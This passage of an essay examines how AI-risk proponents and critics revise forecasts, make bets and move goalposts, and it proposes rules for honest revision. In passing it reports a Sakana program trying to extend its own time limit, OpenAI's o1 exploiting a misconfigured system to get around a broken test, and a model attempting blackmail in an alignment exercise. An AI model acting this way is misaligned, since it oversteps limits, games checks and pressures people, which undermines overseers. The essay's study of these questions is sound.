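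The bet does count against the claim that Yudkowsky never makes clear predictions. So does the complaint that his predictions have been wrong, since he must have made some for that to be true. Garfinkel wrote *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* to draw attention to the negative side of that record. His impression was that a "dramatic and seemingly overconfident belief" about technology and its risks had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage of his career. Barnett and colleagues would have a stronger case if they said that Yudkowsky has made few checkable predictions about misalignment in the systems that come before superintelligence.

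### Forecasts that moved both ways

The AI Futures Project publishes its forecast dates, so its changes of mind are easy to follow. By November 2025, three *AI 2027* authors had moved their dates for strong AGI later, as their joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor showed. Sceptics could reasonably have asked whether the group would keep moving the date later forever.

A year later, the group moved sharply in the other direction. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. This milestone differs from the one they forecast in 2025,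 so the gap between the two sets of dates doesn't measure how far their views moved.

These look like honest revisions. The forecasters gave figures, explained what had changed, and had earlier revised their forecasts in a direction that made their warning less urgent. People who care only about raising the alarm wouldn't have done that. But forecasts that change this much in so short a time are less reliable than any one set of dates suggests, and evidence from a single laboratory is thin support for such a large change.

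The exception for a deliberate slowdown is fair, because a forecast that assumes people carry on isn't wrong if they stop. But it could become an excuse if 2027 passes without the predicted AI and the authors blame some modest new regulation. They can prevent this by saying now what would count as "substantial".

### When critics move the goalposts

Critics also have ways of avoiding evidence. In *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* (2024), Scott Alexander complained that people discount each alarming behaviour once an AI shows it. His examples included a research program by the Japanese company Sakana that tried to extend its own time limit, and OpenAI's o1 model, which got around a broken hacking test by exploiting a badly configured system. Both incidents had mundane explanations, and he worried that there would always be one.

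A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay described the same pattern in reactions to experiments. Critics ask for evidence that AI might deceive people, researchers build a situation in which it does, and critics then dismiss the result because the situation was artificial. The researchers were only trying to show that such behaviour was plausible.

Critics can fairly discount some of these demonstrations. Willison (2026), a programmer's blog, quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who told a journalist that the point of the blackmail exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers". Researchers who wanted a vivid result are unlikely to have chosen a typical situation. The exercise is therefore weak evidence of how often AI blackmails people in ordinary use, but it still disproves the claim that no current model would try.

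Alexander's complaint is harder to prove against a particular person, because people move the goalposts only if they have already said what evidence would persuade them. Most people who were unmoved by the blackmail experiment had never said that blackmail would persuade them. They may disagree with the people who did say so.

Bets avoid this difficulty because they record who doubted what. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a wager made soon after GPT-4 came out. Michael Vassar bet against AI, and the two sides agreed on a judge in case of a dispute. AI reached gold-medal standard in 2025. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (July 2026) reports that two Chinese companies announced perfect scores the following summer. Vassar was wrong, but he had stated his doubt clearly enough for us to know that. He would be moving the goalposts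 only if he now said that winning a gold medal had never been a good test.

Vassar asked the writer how to turn winning such bets into "people actually updating", which is a good question because a loser can pay up without changing any wider belief. Christiano did better by writing down beforehand how a loss would change his other forecasts.

Critics' predictions are much harder to test when they include no date. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 14.5 hours on METR's measure of AI ability, meaning it had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take skilled humans that long. In *AI #157*, Zvi Mowshowitz mocked people who had said two weeks earlier that progress would follow a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens out. He conceded that they might be right next time and that nobody could tell in theory, which made the claim "perfect cope". No number of new records can disprove a claim that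 progress will level off eventually. But Mowshowitz doesn't name these people in that passage, so readers can't check whether any of them gave a date.

The same post shows the danger of judging a forecast too soon. It says the result mostly invalidated Ajeya Cotra's forecast that the measure would reach 24 hours only at the end of 2026. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) put public models at up to 27 hours. METR was using new, harder tasks by then, so the comparison is rough, but her forecast looks much better than it did in the spring.

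Optimists who make predictions may find them no easier to test than the pessimists'. One of MIRI's defenders compared the debate to an argument about a fire. People who warned that the fire would grow made a risky prediction if their opponents said it would go out. They did not if their opponents agreed that it would grow but thought the dog in the house would survive. If two people expect the same events until the very end, neither can test the other's view before then.

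Barnett and colleagues say that AI becomes safer as developers find and fix problems, and they cite the improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-5. If later models became harder to control despite more effort, that would count against this claim. They could strengthen their case by saying how much worse things would have to get to change their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor have done something similar by naming a result that would refute their forecast of gradual change.

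### Rules for both sides

Anyone who changes an argument should quote the old version and say what is wrong with it. A proponent might write, "I used to think the main danger was leaving out a value. I now think developers can't reliably give an AI any value, and I base my argument on that instead." A critic might write, "I said no model would try blackmail. One did, in an artificial test, so I now claim only that it is rare in ordinary use." If only the emphasis has changed, the writer should point to the earlier passage that makes the same argument.

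After revising an argument, writers should say how the change affects their confidence. "My estimate has gone from 60 percent to 45" is ideal, but "slightly less worried" is far better than nothing. "Just as worried" is too, if the writer explains what has made up for the lost argument. Carlsmith's 2022 revision gave a new overall estimate but not the reason for it.

Before the next important result arrives, both sides should say what they expect and how much a surprise would change their view. The prediction can be about something much smaller than the end of the world. For example, a proponent could name a safety test that would be reassuring if models kept passing it, and a critic could name a failure that would be alarming if it happened outside a laboratory.

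People who do these things deserve credit, even from opponents who still disagree with them. Collier openly withdrew her overstatement about the intelligence explosion, and Christiano published the terms on which he would admit that Yudkowsky had been right. A proponent who quotes Collier's withdrawal should also quote the narrower objection she kept. A critic who reports that the AI Futures Project once moved its dates later should mention that it has since moved them earlier.
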